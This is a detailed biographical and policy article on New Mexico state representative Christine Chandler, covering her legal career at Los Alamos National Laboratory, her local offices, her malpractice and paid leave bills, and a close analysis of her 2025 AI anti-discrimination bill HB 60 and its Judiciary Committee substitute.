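# Christine Chandler: New Mexico legislator, attorney and sponsor of AI bills

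## Who is Christine Chandler, and what did she do before entering the legislature?

Christine Chandler (born June 21, 1958) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician. Since January 2019 she has represented District 43 in the New Mexico House of Representatives, which covers Los Alamos County and parts of Sandoval and Santa Fe counties. She chairs the House Judiciary Committee, which reviews the legal content of bills. Before entering the legislature, she worked for about two decades as an in-house attorney at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in her district.

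Chandler comes up in debates on AI law because of two bills. House Bill 60, a broad 2025 measure against discrimination by automated decision systems, died in the House. In 2026 she introduced House Bill 28, a narrower bill about transparency. She had been a lawyer for about forty years when she wrote these bills, and she is not a technologist by training.

### Law school, Santa Fe and the laboratory

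Chandler graduated from Smith College in Massachusetts in 1980 with a degree in economics and earned a law degree from Boston College in 1984. She also holds a master of laws, an advanced law degree, from Georgetown University in Washington. The Albuquerque Journal reported in a 2018 profile that she won a school board seat at 19, during the Nixon years. She turned 19 in June 1977, almost three years after Nixon resigned, so either the age or the president is wrong.

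From 1984 she practiced at Montgomery & Andrews, a law firm in Santa Fe, the state capital. By the early 1990s she had moved to the laboratory. A former Energy Department employee who met her then described her work in *Why Christine Chandler Is Excellent Choice To Represent Us*, a letter to the editor published in the Los Alamos Daily Post during the 2018 campaign. The writer recalled that the laboratory sent Chandler to Washington for three months to help the department's safeguards section, which keeps nuclear material accounted for and out of the wrong hands. The writer also said that she moved to Los Alamos itself in 1993.

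Los Alamos National Laboratory began in 1943 as the secret site where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs, and weapons are still its main work. Its *Los Alamos Newsletter* (2003) listed the safety and reliability of the American nuclear stockpile as the laboratory's first task, followed by technology against weapons of mass destruction and cleanup of what the Cold War left behind. More recently, the federal government chose it as one of two sites to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Quality Assurance Over Glovebox Procurements at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2024).

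The federal government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory but hires contractors to run it. The University of California held the contract for decades, until Los Alamos National Security, a company in which the university was a partner, took over in 2006. The laboratory's lawyers have an unusual job because their client is the contractor, while the secrets and equipment belong to the United States. Frank Dickson, who headed the legal office in Chandler's time, told Congress in 2003 that his lawyers had to help ensure that only reliable people reached classified information and that the Energy Department heard about unusual events. They also had to make sure that managers had accurate facts before disciplining or dismissing anyone, and that government property stayed where it belonged. He called the interests involved "multiple, parallel and somewhat competing."

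Chandler was a senior attorney in the Litigation Management and Benefits Group when she retired in March 2013, according to Clark's July 2013 Los Alamos Daily Post article, *Christine Chandler Submits Letter of Interest for Los Alamos County Probate Judge*. In the article, she described herself as "very familiar with the formalities required for court pleadings and filings." Her work there was on the employer's side, which is somewhat relevant because her 2025 bill would have put new duties on employers, among others. After retiring, she opened a private practice, Chandler Law of Los Alamos.

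### The 2003 hearing

One episode from her years at the laboratory has come up again since she entered politics. In 2002 the FBI was investigating employees suspected of using laboratory accounts to buy camping gear, tools and many other items for themselves. A separate case concerned an attempt to buy a Ford Mustang with a laboratory purchase card. That November the laboratory fired two of its security investigators, Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, who had been helping the FBI and said managers were obstructing them. A congressional subcommittee held hearings on the affair in February and March 2003.

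In testimony transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Investigation of Management Problems at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003), Walp accused several officials, Dickson above all, and mentioned Chandler in a few passages. He testified that the FBI had let him see its notes, and that Chandler came to his office and demanded to take the notes back to her own office. He said that when he refused, she became argumentative and told him she did not care about anybody's constitutional rights or about interfering with an FBI prosecution. In his written statement he called this an attempt at "verbal intimidation." He also said she had run a second inquiry into the Mustang case, and that it could have obstructed the FBI's.

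The Albuquerque Journal reported in 2018 that Chandler denied trying to intimidate him. She did not testify at the hearings, but Dickson did, and he described her role differently. He said she had opened discussions with Walp and the FBI agent on the theft case at his request, and they agreed that Walp or Doran would sit in on FBI interviews and write summaries for the legal office. The laboratory needed the summaries, he said, because the suspects were still working in a highly sensitive area and somebody had to decide whether they could stay there. He thought Walp and Doran had mistaken a legitimate request for interference.

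Both men, then, described Chandler as seeking information about the FBI's case for the laboratory's lawyers. It is less clear whether she was entitled to everything she asked for, because the agreement Dickson described covered summaries by the laboratory's investigators, and Walp was talking about the FBI's own notes. As for what she said in Walp's office, it is his word against hers. Neither Walp nor Dickson was disinterested. Walp had lost his job partly because of Dickson's complaints, and Dickson was defending himself against much more serious accusations than Walp made against Chandler. Doran named nine officials in his opening statement, but not Chandler. The University of California rehired both investigators as consultants and replaced the laboratory's director and deputy director. Chandler stayed at the laboratory for another ten years.

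### County offices

Meanwhile, she had built a second career in local government. Los Alamos is unusual in New Mexico because a single government, with its own charter, runs both the town and the county. Its seven council members, elected countywide to four-year terms, pass ordinances, adopt the budget and hire the manager who runs the staff. Chandler first won a seat in 1996 and served from 1997 to 2000, including time as vice chair and, in 1999, as chair. She won a seat again in 2016 and was vice chair in 2018. The League of Women Voters' *Lunch with a Leader 3-19-26 Representative Christine Chandler* (2026) credits her with two terms on the council, which is correct if one includes the second, which she left after two years for the state House.

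In *Chris Chandler's Experience, Expertise, Excellent Track Record Deserves Our Vote*, a letter supporting her 2016 campaign, Wheeler and Hopkins pointed to her work in these posts on the downtown plan, the comprehensive plan, and the process for initiatives and referenda. A comprehensive plan guides how a community uses its land, while initiatives and referenda let residents propose a local law themselves or force a vote on one the council has passed. Wheeler and Hopkins wrote that in each case she made sure the final documents reflected the public's interests. This is campaign praise, and it does not identify any particular provision as hers, but it shows that the work her supporters thought worth advertising was mostly drafting rules.

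Chandler served on two committees that reviewed the county charter, one in the 1990s and another from 2009 to 2011. Wheeler and Hopkins thought her useful there because as council chair she had seen how the charter worked in practice. In March 2026, by then a committee chair in the state House, she was scheduled to speak at a League lunch on what the county council can and cannot do.

She also sat on the county's Planning and Zoning Commission. According to Los Alamos County's *County accepting applications for Planning and Zoning Commission* (2025), the commission reviews and decides development applications. She has served on the state's Commission on Access to Justice, which the New Mexico Supreme Court created to expand civil legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

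Chandler's only judicial office was probate judge of Los Alamos County, a small post. A probate court oversees the transfer of a dead person's property and appoints a personal representative, who settles the estate and passes what is left to the heirs or creditors, according to Los Alamos County's *Probate Court*. The county court takes only informal cases, which in practice are uncontested; disputes go to the state district court. Chandler told Clark that the court heard about twenty cases a year. Any adult resident of the county can be the judge, lawyer or not. Chandler had never practiced probate law, as she said in her letter of application. She argued that an attorney could read the statutes and case law without help, and that much of the job was checking that filings were complete and followed state law. She also wanted to run an outreach program to teach residents what the court did.

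In August 2013 the council chose her from six candidates for probate judge, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Council Appoints Christine Chandler for Probate Judge*. She was elected to the seat in November 2014 for a term ending in 2018. She resigned in February 2016, citing "other current and prospective commitments" in a letter quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos County Probate Judge Vacancy* (2016). Wheeler and Hopkins wrote that she had stepped down to run for the council.

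### Analyst in the Senate, and how the legislature works

Starting in 2014, Chandler worked during legislative sessions as an analyst for the Senate Judiciary Committee, under Senator Richard Martinez. Clark (2019), in *Behind The Scenes With Incoming Rep. Chris Chandler*, credited her with four years' experience, while the supporter's letter from the 2018 campaign mentioned only the last three sessions. Either way, she saw both kinds of session that New Mexico holds before she became a member, and the difference between them matters a good deal to anyone trying to pass a bill.

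The legislature has a House of 70 members, who serve two-year terms, and a Senate of 42, who serve four-year terms. When Chandler worked there, New Mexico was the only state that paid its legislators no salary, though they received a daily allowance and mileage. Most therefore had other jobs or were retired, and they had little staff of their own. Committees relied heavily on their analysts, who read each bill before the hearing and told members what it would change and what problems it might have. On a judiciary committee, these problems are usually legal, such as an overly broad definition or a penalty that conflicts with an existing statute.

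A bill goes first to one or more committees in the chamber where a member introduces it, then to a vote of that whole chamber, and then through the same steps in the other chamber. If both chambers pass it in the same form, it goes to the governor. A committee can kill a bill by never voting on it. It can also amend the text or, if the changes are extensive, propose a rewritten bill called a committee substitute. The substitute keeps the original bill's number but may do something different, so it helps to check which version people are arguing about.

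The New Mexico legislature's regular session lasts up to 60 days in odd-numbered years, and members may introduce bills on any subject. Chandler's first session as a member ran from January 15 to March 16, 2019. In even-numbered years the limit is 30 days, and the state constitution requires bills to be germane. A bill is germane if it concerns the budget or revenue, if the governor requests its subject in a special message, or if the governor vetoed it after the previous regular session. A bill on a subject such as AI would ordinarily need the governor's message to get a hearing in an even-numbered year.

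A bill that has not passed both chambers when a session ends does not carry over, and its sponsor has to start again with a new one. Much of the preparation therefore happens between sessions, in interim committees of House and Senate members. They meet in the summer and fall to hear from experts and agencies, study problems and draft bills for January. They cannot pass bills, but their endorsement gives a bill a head start in a short session. Chandler now chairs the interim committee on courts, corrections and justice.

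## How did she reach the House, and what has she done there?

The District 43 seat came open in 2018, when Stephanie Garcia Richard, the Democrat who held it, ran for state land commissioner. Chandler, by then vice chair of the county council, ran for it, as did another councilor, Peter Sheehey. She beat him in the June Democratic primary by 54.8% to 45.2%, or 342 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *New Mexico House of Representatives District 43*. In November she defeated the Republican, Lisa Shin, by 62.1% to 37.9%. No opponent since the primary has come as close as Sheehey did.

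### A former swing seat

District 43's reputation as a swing seat was somewhat out of date by the time Chandler ran. Garcia Richard took the seat from a Republican incumbent by 331 votes in 2012, and in 2014 Ballotpedia counted it among the districts that could decide which party controlled the House. A national Republican committee that works on state elections still listed it as a race to watch in 2016. But the Democratic share of the vote had grown in each election, from 51.2% in 2012 to 58.9% in 2016.

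At the time, the district also included part of Rio Arriba County. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Democrats Dominate Los Alamos County Midterms* (2018) gave the result as 6,110 votes to 3,945. That is well short of the full count, apparently because it covers only Los Alamos County. If so, the county cast about three-quarters of the vote, and Chandler's share was slightly higher in the rest of the district (66%) than in her home county (61%).

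In 2020 she won again, with 61.6% of the vote against the Republican David Hampton. The legislature redrew the district in 2021, dropping the Rio Arriba portion. She had no opponent in the 2022 or 2024 general election. Chris Luchini won the 2024 Libertarian primary for the seat by 18 votes to 13, but he does not appear in the November results. According to Ballotpedia, Chandler still raised $174,805 for the 2022 race, more than she and Hampton together had raised in 2020.

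In March 2026, Chandler filed to run for a fifth term. Clark (2026), in *Fifteen Los Alamos Residents File Candidacy For Office*, described her as seeking a third, but she had already won in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Los Alamos County's *Candidates* (2026) lists nobody else for the seat on the November 3 ballot, which put her on course to start the new term in January 2027.

### Committee posts

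Chandler's first committee assignments, in January 2019, were Taxation and Revenue, Judiciary, and Enrolling and Engrossing, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Christine Chandler Sworn In As House Dist. 43 Representative*. Enrolling and Engrossing prepares the official copies of bills. She has since chaired the other two committees, which are more important.

Chandler wrote in the League of Women Voters of Los Alamos' *Los Alamos Primary Voter Guide 2026* (2026) that she chaired Taxation and Revenue before moving to Judiciary, but she gave no dates. She must have left that chairmanship by the 2024 session, because the New Mexico Legislature's *House Committee Assignments by Member* (2024) lists her as chair of Judiciary and an ordinary member of Taxation and Revenue. She also had a seat on Rules and Order of Business. The Legislature's *House Standing Committees* (2026) lists her in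 the same three posts. Between sessions she chairs the interim Courts, Corrections and Justice Committee.

The Speaker of the House appoints committees and their chairs, according to Ballotpedia's *Judiciary Committee, New Mexico House of Representatives*, so Chandler depends on the Speaker, Javier Martínez, for her post. Martínez and the majority leader, Reena Szczepanski, also sit on her committee, which makes it unusually senior. A chair who ignored the leadership's wishes would achieve little there.

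The House's standing committees, including Judiciary, have no formal statement of purpose or jurisdiction, a committee chair told the Levin Center, which studies how legislatures oversee government. In practice Judiciary gets bills that create a crime, a penalty or a right to sue, as a great many bills do.

The chair's main power is deciding whether and when the committee hears a bill. A bill she leaves off the agenda dies without anyone having to vote against it. In 2026 Judiciary met on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons, or about a dozen regular meetings in a 30-day session. A bill heard in the last week can pass the committee and still run out of time.

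Rewriting a bill takes more cooperation. The chair can bring the sponsor and the objectors together to work out a committee substitute, but a majority has to adopt it. Judiciary had seven Democrats and four Republicans in 2026, so two Democrats could defeat her by voting with all four Republicans.

Chandler's own bills also go through the Judiciary Committee, which has replaced the text of some of them, including her 2025 AI bill. She may have wanted the changes or needed them to win votes later, so a substitute isn't evidence that she lost an argument in the committee. Two of her biggest bills outside AI, on medical malpractice and paid family leave, changed substantially before a House vote.

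### Medical malpractice

New Mexico is short of doctors, and many doctors there blame the state's malpractice law. In a survey that the Legislative Finance Committee, the legislature's budget committee, published in January 2026, about two-thirds of the state's physicians said they were considering leaving. They most often cited punitive damages as the reason, according to *Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham Signs Medical Malpractice Reform Bill* (Dinelli, 2026). Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, in addition to compensating the patient for the injury.

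Chandler's House Bill 99 caps punitive damages in medical malpractice cases at $1 million for an independent provider, $6 million for a locally owned hospital and $15 million for a large health system, according to the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Governor signs medical malpractice reform, other health care bills into law* (2026). The bill also makes punitive damages harder to win. Patients used to need a preponderance of the evidence, enough to show that the claim was more likely true than not. They now need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, and a judge has to review the claim for punitive damages before it can proceed.

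Supporters argued that caps would lower insurance premiums, making it cheaper to practice in the state, and that more doctors would then come or stay. Opponents said that caps would reduce injured patients' access to justice without improving the supply of doctors. The survey is good evidence that doctors dislike the threat of punitive damages, but weaker evidence that caps would keep them in the state, because doctors who consider leaving may never leave, and those who cite punitive damages may have other reasons too. The survey also could not show whether caps would lower premiums.

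Chandler called the bill a "balanced approach" and a "reasonable compromise," News From The States reported. She also said it would bring New Mexico closer to the law in neighboring states, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Governor signs medical malpractice bill, predicts it will deliver quick results*. The compromise is most visible in the tiers, which protect a small practice far more than a hospital chain. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham predicted quick results, while Chandler said the bill was an important step but "not the only step." In the League's guide she listed others, including recruitment programs, more residency places, help with student loans and a larger medical school. She added that people also cite poor schools and unsafe neighborhoods as obstacles to recruiting.

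The negotiations had lasted more than a year and were often tense, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *New Mexico governor signs major medical malpractice bill into law* (2026). Chandler's co-sponsors included Gail Armstrong, the Republican leader in the House. BillSponsor's *New Mexico House Bill 99* (2026) lists a Judiciary substitute, followed by the House's 66 to 3 vote to pass the bill on February 14.

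The harder fight for Chandler, a Democrat, was in the Democratic-controlled Senate, where the Judiciary Committee added amendments to her bill. KOTS's *Healthcare Reform Signed Into Law* reported that Crystal Brantley, a Republican senator, said the amendments would have weakened the bill and led a successful effort to remove them on the floor. The Senate then passed the bill 40 to 2 on February 17, two days before the session ended, and the governor signed it on March 6. The New Mexico Senate Republicans' *Medical Malpractice Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) called it "long-overdue" and a correction to the state's "toxic legal environment," stronger language than Chandler used.

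### Paid sick leave and family leave

Chandler has also campaigned for years for paid time off, which Republicans and business groups have mostly opposed. Her first success was the Healthy Workplaces Act of 2021. She was lead sponsor of the act, which requires private employers to provide up to 64 hours of paid sick leave a year, according to NM Political Report's *Bills to protect LGBTQ rights part of upcoming session*. Workers earn an hour of leave for every 30 hours they work, and the rule took effect in July 2022.

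Chandler and her allies wanted a paid leave program for absences that outlast sick leave, such as those after a birth or a cancer diagnosis. Workers and employers would pay premiums into a state fund, which would replace part of a worker's wages during leave. In February 2024 the House rejected the bill by 36 votes to 34, in the last vote it needed before going to the governor. AP's *New Mexico's Democrat-led House rejects proposal for paid family and medical leave* attributed the defeat to concern about companies' opposition in an election year.

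In 2025 Chandler tried again with House Bill 11, co-sponsored by the Speaker and Mimi Stewart, the president pro tempore of the Senate. It cleared the House health committee 6 to 4 on party lines. Jenifer Jones, a Republican on the committee, objected to "a heavy-handed government" that would force businesses to do things they could not do without closing, the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Fight For Paid Family And Medical Leave Notches Early Victory* reported. Alison Riley of the New Mexico Chamber of Commerce was less absolute, saying there was "definitely a way to craft legislation," according to Dinelli's *2025 New Mexico Legislature Update* (2025).

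Chandler responded by making the program smaller and cheaper. A substitute bill in the House commerce committee offered one parent of a new child $3,000 a month for up to 12 weeks. For other family and medical needs, workers could take up to six weeks of "family wellness leave" at partial pay. Benefits would start in 2028, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Paid Leave Proposal Advances Despite Stiff Opposition*. The state's early childhood department would pay for the parental part, which let the sponsors cut the premiums to 0.15% of wages for employers and 0.2% for employees.

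New Mexico News Port's *Substitute paid family and medical leave bill narrowly passes second House committee* reported that the sponsors told the committee this would cost an employee about $1 a week. At 0.2%, that is right for somebody earning $26,000 a year, but a worker earning $52,000 would pay $2. Both sums are small, but employers also worried about having to cover for absent staff and keep their jobs open. Lower premiums don't reduce those burdens, although the shorter leave does.

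The substitute passed the commerce committee 6 to 5, after one Democrat, Marian Matthews, joined the Republicans. The chamber of commerce in Gallup, a small city near the Arizona border, still considered it a bad bill. "It doesn't matter what you name it," the chamber told members in its *2025 Legislative Update #5* (2025). But the owner of Café Castro, a family business more than 30 years old, asked the committee to vote yes and said many small firms needed the program.

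The House passed the bill on February 28, 2025, by 38 to 31. Democrats held 44 of the 70 seats, so at least six of them did not vote for it. Chandler argued that people who fall ill or have a child may now lose their jobs. "That's not good for families or for business," she said, as quoted in the New Mexico House Democrats' *House Passes Welcome Child and Family Wellness Leave Act*. The Senate tax committee approved the bill by 6 to 4, leaving one more committee to consider it, according to the Gallup Chamber's *2025 Legislative Update #10* (2025).

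The paid family and medical leave proposal did not become law. In the League's 2026 guide, Deb Haaland, then running for governor, still promised to pursue it. A Democratic House candidate told KRWG, in *Martinez, Cadena, Lara and more move onto general elections for New Mexico* (2026), that she wanted to see it "get across the finish line."

Chandler compromised on both bills, but her concessions won much more support for the malpractice bill, House Bill 99, than for the leave bill, House Bill 11. Doctors and Republicans wanted House Bill 99 to pass and were bargaining over its terms. Many opponents of House Bill 11 did not want any state leave program, so a cheaper version won over few of them.

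### Her stated priorities

After her first win, Chandler wrote in *Thank You Los Alamos! Thank You District 43!* that she and many voters cared about public education, affordable health care, the drug abuse crisis and the environment. She was more combative in *Rep. Christine Chandler Addresses League Forum*, a speech from one of her unopposed campaigns. She praised the legislature's recent productivity after what she described as ten years of gridlock, but spent most of the speech warning about candidates who cast doubt on elections and sheriffs who announce which laws they will enforce. She urged voters to question candidates directly on ballot drop boxes, mail-in voting and abortion.

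By the 2026 primary, her priorities had changed. She told the League that she was still working mainly on access to good health care, data privacy, "AI consumer protection regimes" and civil rights, and that she would also keep supporting education and children's welfare. She called for rules on deep water mining and on industries that use a lot of water, including data centers. She wanted the state or local governments to assess the environmental and social effects of large development projects, inform the public, and require developers to reduce the harm where appropriate.

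She also said that when she prepares a bill, she consults constituents, interest groups, colleagues in both chambers and executive branch staff, studies the policy, and often looks at what has worked in other states.

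## Why did she take up AI, and what would her 2025 bill have required?

Chandler presented House Bill 60 as consumer protection. In *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature*, an article in the University of New Mexico's student newspaper, The Daily Lobo, she said she wanted to reduce the harm done by algorithms with built-in bias, discrimination and inaccurate information. During the 2025 session, she told Jones (2025), for a series on Sandoval County's legislators, that more companies were using AI to screen people for leases, jobs, loans and insurance, and that her bill would introduce testing for discrimination.

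New Mexico legislators had started to look at AI before then. According to MultiState's *New Mexico*, a guide to the state's AI policy, the Science, Technology and Telecommunications Committee met in July 2023 and discussed AI's effects on civil liberties and criminal justice and its use in spreading misinformation. It discussed transparency in AI that November. In the two interviews, Chandler did not mention those meetings or her years at the laboratory.

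Much of the bill came from Colorado, which in 2024 passed what the National Conference of State Legislatures calls the first comprehensive AI law in the country. Like Chandler's bill, the Colorado AI Act addresses algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people and divides duties between those who build AI systems and those who use them. Bedeaux (2025), in *Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's education study committee, called Chandler's rewritten bill "substantively similar" to the Colorado act. One difference was that Colorado's law appeared to leave out state agencies. In 2026, a negotiated replacement for Colorado's act, Senate Bill 189, cleared its first committee 5 to 0, according to TSS Colorado's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

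### What the bill covered

The New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the bill as Chandler and three House colleagues introduced it, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors a person because of age, race, disability, religion or another protected status. Including impact meant the definition could cover a system that disadvantages a group without using its members' race or age as an input. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing discrimination law, so unequal results would not have been enough by themselves.

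Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. A decision could be consequential in seven fields: education, employment, lending and other financial services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The list did not include policing or sentencing. The Daily Lobo cited two well-known examples of the problem: an Amazon hiring tool that was biased against women, and COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. HB 60 would have covered a tool like Amazon's, but apparently not COMPAS.

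The bill would also have counted a bank as complying if it was already under equivalent rules on AI. It exempted work under a federal contract unless that work involved a high-risk system for employment or housing decisions. Most of what Los Alamos National Laboratory does would therefore have fallen outside the act, but any software it used to choose employees would have been covered.

### One employer, one screening tool

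Suppose a hotel company in Santa Fe with 80 full-time employees buys a program that reads job applications and scores them from 0 to 100. The manager interviews everyone who scores above 70. In the bill's terms, the software company is the developer and the hotel is the deployer. The program is high-risk even though the manager makes the final choice, because its score determines who gets an interview.

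The software company would have to use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. It would also have to give the hotel documentation on the program's purpose and known limitations, how the company had tested it for bias, and how the hotel should monitor it. A summary of the training data would have to include the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender and racial group. On its website, the company would list the kinds of high-risk systems it sold and explain how it managed the risk of discrimination. It could withhold trade secrets if it told consumers it was doing so and why.

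The hotel would have its own duty of reasonable care and would need a risk management policy that met standards set by the New Mexico Department of Justice. It would have to assess the program's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would cover the program's uses, data, measured performance and any risk of discrimination. The hotel would also have to describe its high-risk systems on its website and tell each applicant, before using the program, that a score would play a part in the decision.

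If an applicant scored 55 and got no interview, the hotel would have to give her a statement of the main reasons, how far the score contributed, and what data the program had used and where it came from. If the program had misread her employment dates, she could correct them. She could also appeal, with human review "if technically feasible," which it would be here because a manager could read her application.

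Suppose the hotel's next assessment shows that the program unlawfully marks down applicants over 50. The hotel would have to notify the Department of Justice as soon as possible and within 90 days. If the hotel also sent the software company a credible report, that would be a "risk incident," and the company would have 90 days to disclose the program's discrimination risks to the department and to every customer it knew of. One hotel's discovery could then protect applicants at many other businesses. But the bill did not require the hotel to tell the software company, so the hotel might have told only the department.

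The department would write the detailed rules by January 1, 2027, six months after the act took effect, and could then enforce the act. From then on, the applicant could also sue the hotel or the software company. She could ask a court to declare that they had broken the law (declaratory relief) or to order them to stop (injunctive relief), and she could recover attorney fees. This part of the bill did not offer her damages, but the bill also made any violation an unfair practice under the state's Unfair Practices Act, so a defendant could face that act's remedies too.

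### The Judiciary Committee's rewrite

The bill went first to the House Consumer and Public Affairs Committee, where Chandler testified with Cris Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Steve Wimmer, an adviser to the advocacy group TCAI. The committee approved it 4 to 1 on January 30, 2025, according to the New Mexico Legislature's official report (2025). TCAI's *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025) gives the vote as 5 to 1, but the official report names the five members who voted and lists a sixth as absent.

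The bill went next to Judiciary, Chandler's own committee. On February 24 the committee replaced the text and recommended the new version by 8 to 3, according to its report to the House (New Mexico Legislature, 2025). Chandler, the Speaker and the majority leader all voted for it.

The New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025) kept the bill's basic structure and fixed some poor drafting. The original bill listed technologies that were not high-risk, including spreadsheets, spell checkers and chatbots that answer questions. But it excluded them "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, which was also the definition of a high-risk system, so the list excluded nothing. The substitute removed that condition, which would have given the exclusions some effect.

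Bedeaux thought this solved a problem with the first version, under which general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude might have counted as high-risk. The new exclusion seems narrower than Bedeaux thought, because it covered technology that communicates with consumers solely to inform them, answer their questions or make recommendations. The act would probably still have applied if a manager asked a chatbot to rank job applicants, since that is a different use.

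The software industry had asked for narrower definitions. Wilson (2025), writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, objected that the original bill's definition of "substantial factor," which included any AI output that assisted in a decision and could influence it, was very broad. Wilson pointed to a Virginia bill under which the output had to be the principal basis for the decision. The substitute was simpler, but it still covered a score or recommendation used as a "partial basis," which was much broader than Wilson wanted.

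Wilson also said the bill lacked the European Union AI Act's exemptions for preparatory tasks and for systems with sufficient human review. She was only partly right, since the original bill exempted some pattern-detecting tools that were not meant to replace a human assessment without sufficient human review. It also exempted tools for narrow procedural tasks. The substitute dropped both exemptions, although Wilson had asked for exemptions to be added.

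The rewrite was also less favorable to small businesses. The original excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from impact assessments if they met several other conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. The substitute changed the exemption to cover systems affecting fewer than 50 consumers. A restaurant with 20 employees and 300 applicants a year could have qualified under the first version but not the second.

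The substitute also stated that public bodies could be deployers. It added gender identity to the protected characteristics and required the department to consult developers, civil rights groups, labor unions and others when writing the rules. It was narrower on education, covering only decisions about enrollment, whereas the original had also covered any "educational opportunity."

The enforcement section changed most. Under the original bill, a company had a defense against the state if it found and fixed a violation through testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, and followed an approved framework for managing risk. That defense had no end date. Under the substitute, companies would have more protection at first, but only temporarily. Before the department issued its rules, it would have to notify a company of a violation and allow 90 days to fix it. For one year after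 the rules came out, the company could use a new defense. After that, it would have neither the defense nor a right to fix the problem first.

Even during that year, the defense would have helped very few companies, because a company had to meet all five of its conditions:

- It discovered the violation through an internal review or by deliberately testing the system for failures.
- It reported the violation and fixed it within seven days of the violation itself, not of its discovery.
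- It was following a risk framework chosen by the department.
- It was a deployer that depended on the developer's documentation to fix the problem.
- The violation was an accident, it affected fewer than 100 consumers, and reasonable diligence would not have uncovered it.

The first and last conditions are hard to reconcile, since a company that finds a fault by reviewing its own system has usually found it through reasonable diligence. The fourth seems to exclude developers entirely, although other parts of the section mention them. Two subsections also conflicted on timing, as one let the department enforce the act once it had issued rules, while the next let it sue before then if a company failed to fix a violation. As written, the section would have given companies little to rely on, though a later committee or a floor amendment could have corrected these problems.

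### Could anyone have applied it?

State agencies raised the more basic question of how anyone would know that a system had discriminated. Leakakos (2025), in an *Agency Bill Analysis* for the Higher Education Department, noted that residents might never realize they had been discriminated against, and called "reasonable care" imprecise. Even after a credible report, investigators might not be able to explain the result, because some systems are "black boxes" that their own developers do not fully understand.

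Sandia National Laboratories, the other nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, went further, saying that there were no established best practices for detecting bias and that existing measures were inconsistent and sometimes in conflict, according to Hilla (2025) in *Fiscal Impact Report*. In the hotel example, a program could recommend the same share of older and younger applicants and still make more mistakes about the older ones, so whether it passed would depend on the measure. The department could have settled some of this in its rules, but deployers would have had to start preparing without knowing the answer. Sandia suggested focusing on transparency instead.

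Consumer Reports saw the same problem but supported the bill. It argued that civil rights and consumer laws already applied to AI, but that black-box systems made cases hard to bring. It said HB 60 would help by giving people information about the decisions made about them. This is a good answer to the claim that existing law was enough, but a weaker answer to Sandia's claim, because a rejected applicant could have the hotel's full explanation and still not know whether the program treated her age group unfairly.

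Other agencies worried about their own workload. The Department of Information Technology called the definition of high-risk systems very broad. It wanted to exempt state agencies in exchange for explicit oversight of their AI by the department and the Office of Cybersecurity. The committee instead defined deployers to include public bodies. The courts' administrative office had estimated $400,000 in staffing costs under the original bill, and Hilla expected the substitute to cost more. Hilla could not estimate the total cost to state government but described it as "likely substantial" from the 2027 budget year.

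Bedeaux warned that the undefined term "educational opportunity" might extend the act to scholarships, career counseling and even a school's strategic planning. That was a fair criticism of the original bill, but the substitute had already removed the term from its list of consequential decisions. Bedeaux and Hilla both still included it in their summaries.

The Department of Justice, which would have had the most work under the bill, raised fewer objections. In *Agency Bill Analysis*, a staff analysis that does not represent the department's official position, Mendez (2025) noted that the bill provided no money for rulemaking and enforcement but that there would be time to request it. Mendez also found two drafting problems. The bill let companies label documents as "proprietary information," a category that the state's public records law does not expressly protect, and a reference to municipal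 laws might have let a city alter how the act worked there. The substitute bill corrected the first problem but not the second.

### Business objections and the end of the bill

Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called Chandler's goal "laudable" but urged the first committee not to pass the bill as drafted. He objected mainly to lawsuits by consumers, which he said had long been abused, particularly against small businesses. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and said nobody had worked out where New Mexico law already covered AI and where it left gaps.

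The lawsuit objection is weaker than it would be against a bill offering large damages, but a small company that lost a case could still have to pay both its own legal fees and the other side's. Richards also cited a Chamber finding that 98% of small businesses use some kind of AI-enabled tool. That figure has little bearing on HB 60, because most such tools do not help decide who gets a job or a loan. His point about the patchwork is stronger, because a software company selling in both Colorado and New Mexico would have had to comply with two similar but different laws, and New Mexico is a small market.

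The state's Economic Development Department made the related argument that the cost of complying could hold back new AI products. TCAI replied in *The New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act (HB 60) explained in plain language* (2025) that the bill protected research and testing before a product went on sale. It did not mention that the protection excluded tests under real-world conditions, which a young company may need before it can sell anything.

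A supporter, not Chandler, gave that reply. In her interviews with the Daily Lobo and Jones, Chandler argued for the bill's purpose and did not discuss lawsuits, compliance costs or the patchwork. The closest she came to responding was voting for the substitute bill, which clarified several definitions but kept consumers' right to sue and gave small employers less relief than before.

She had told the Daily Lobo that HB 60 was not a "message bill," one that a legislator introduces to make a point without expecting it to pass. After the Judiciary vote, it still needed the approval of the full House and then the Senate, but it never got a House vote. The online trackers differ on how it ended. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the Judiciary report, which it dates to February 25, as the last action. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds "Action Postponed Indefinitely" under the same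 date. That phrase more likely describes the bill's final status, listed under the last date the tracker had, than a House decision to shelve the bill on the day it received a favorable report.

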